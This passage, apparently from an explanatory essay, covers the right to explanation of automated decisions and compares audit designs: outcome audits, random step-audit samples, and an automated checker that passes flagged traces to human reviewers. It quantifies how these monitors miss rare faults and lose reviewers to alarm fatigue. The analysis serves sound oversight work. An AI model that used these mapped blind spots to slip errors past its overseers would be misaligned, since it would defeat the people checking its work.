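The same work cites the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warn that an accurate explanation isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct the decision. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan. If it tells her that income lowered her score by 0.31, she has nothing to act on. But if it tells her that the system used an income of €18,000, she can point out that she earns €28,000. An auditor who checked only the steps would have missed this false premise, so giving people reasons can also make decisions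 more accurate.

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that the law should require a justification as well as an account of the algorithm. If a bank tells a loan applicant, "The system lowered your score because you moved house three times," that may be a faithful account of the computation, but it doesn't show that refusing the loan was fair. This is a good objection to treating a faithful trace as a sufficient explanation. But a justification unrelated to the decision would be no better, because the bank could invent one for any refusal. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, a European consumer organisation, calls for people to get explanations without having to ask, and to be able to complain if an organisation doesn't comply.

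### Combining outcome audits with step audits

A common-sense approach is for overseers to judge routine cases by their results, and to audit the reasoning steps only in unfamiliar cases and a small random sample of routine ones.

The cost rule shows why this can work. In the earlier example, the system was right 98 percent of the time, each error cost £1,000, and auditing every answer wasn't worthwhile. Suppose the system is right on 99 percent of familiar cases, which make up nine tenths of the total, and on 89 percent of unfamiliar ones. Auditing a familiar case costs £49.90 and prevents an average loss of £7, while auditing an unfamiliar case costs £48.90 and prevents an average loss of £77. The overseer should therefore audit the unfamiliar tenth, even though auditing everything would lose money.

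Each part of the design has weaknesses. Results from routine cases can arrive late, and some never arrive. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so mistaken refusals never appear in its results. It could lend to a few rejected applicants chosen at random, but some of them would default.

A random sample is likely to miss rare faults. If 10 cases in 10,000 have a certain fault, a 2 percent sample has only an 18 percent chance of including any of them. If auditors catch 70 percent of the faults in the cases they check, the chance of finding one falls to 13 percent. The sample is more useful for estimating how common invalid steps are in routine cases, which auditors can't learn from unfamiliar cases.

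Auditing unfamiliar cases works only if someone can recognise them. A hospital could select patients with unusual ages, missing tests or images from a new scanner, but a dangerous case may look ordinary. Patients with asthma, whom the pneumonia model rated as low-risk, were not unusual in its records. Auditors may also do worse on unfamiliar cases, because the cases are unfamiliar to them too. In the example above, the audit is not worthwhile if it catches fewer than about 44 percent of the wrong answers.

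In another design, an automated checker reads every trace and sends only the answers it flags to a person. Suppose the checker costs £1 per answer and has the same error rates as the original audit. It would flag 11.2 percent of all answers, so if a human review costs £40, the average cost would be about £5.50 per answer. If the reviewer always judged correctly, then even with errors costing only £1,000 each, the two stages would prevent an average loss of £14 per answer, so auditing every answer would be worthwhile.

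This design relies heavily on the checker, because nobody reviews the errors it misses. The reviewer may also miss errors, because seven out of eight flags would be false alarms, and someone who sees that many may start to dismiss them all. If the reviewer overlooked half of the real errors, the benefit would fall to £7, only slightly more than the cost. The overseer can check for this by occasionally adding a flagged answer known to be wrong and recording whether the reviewer rejects it.
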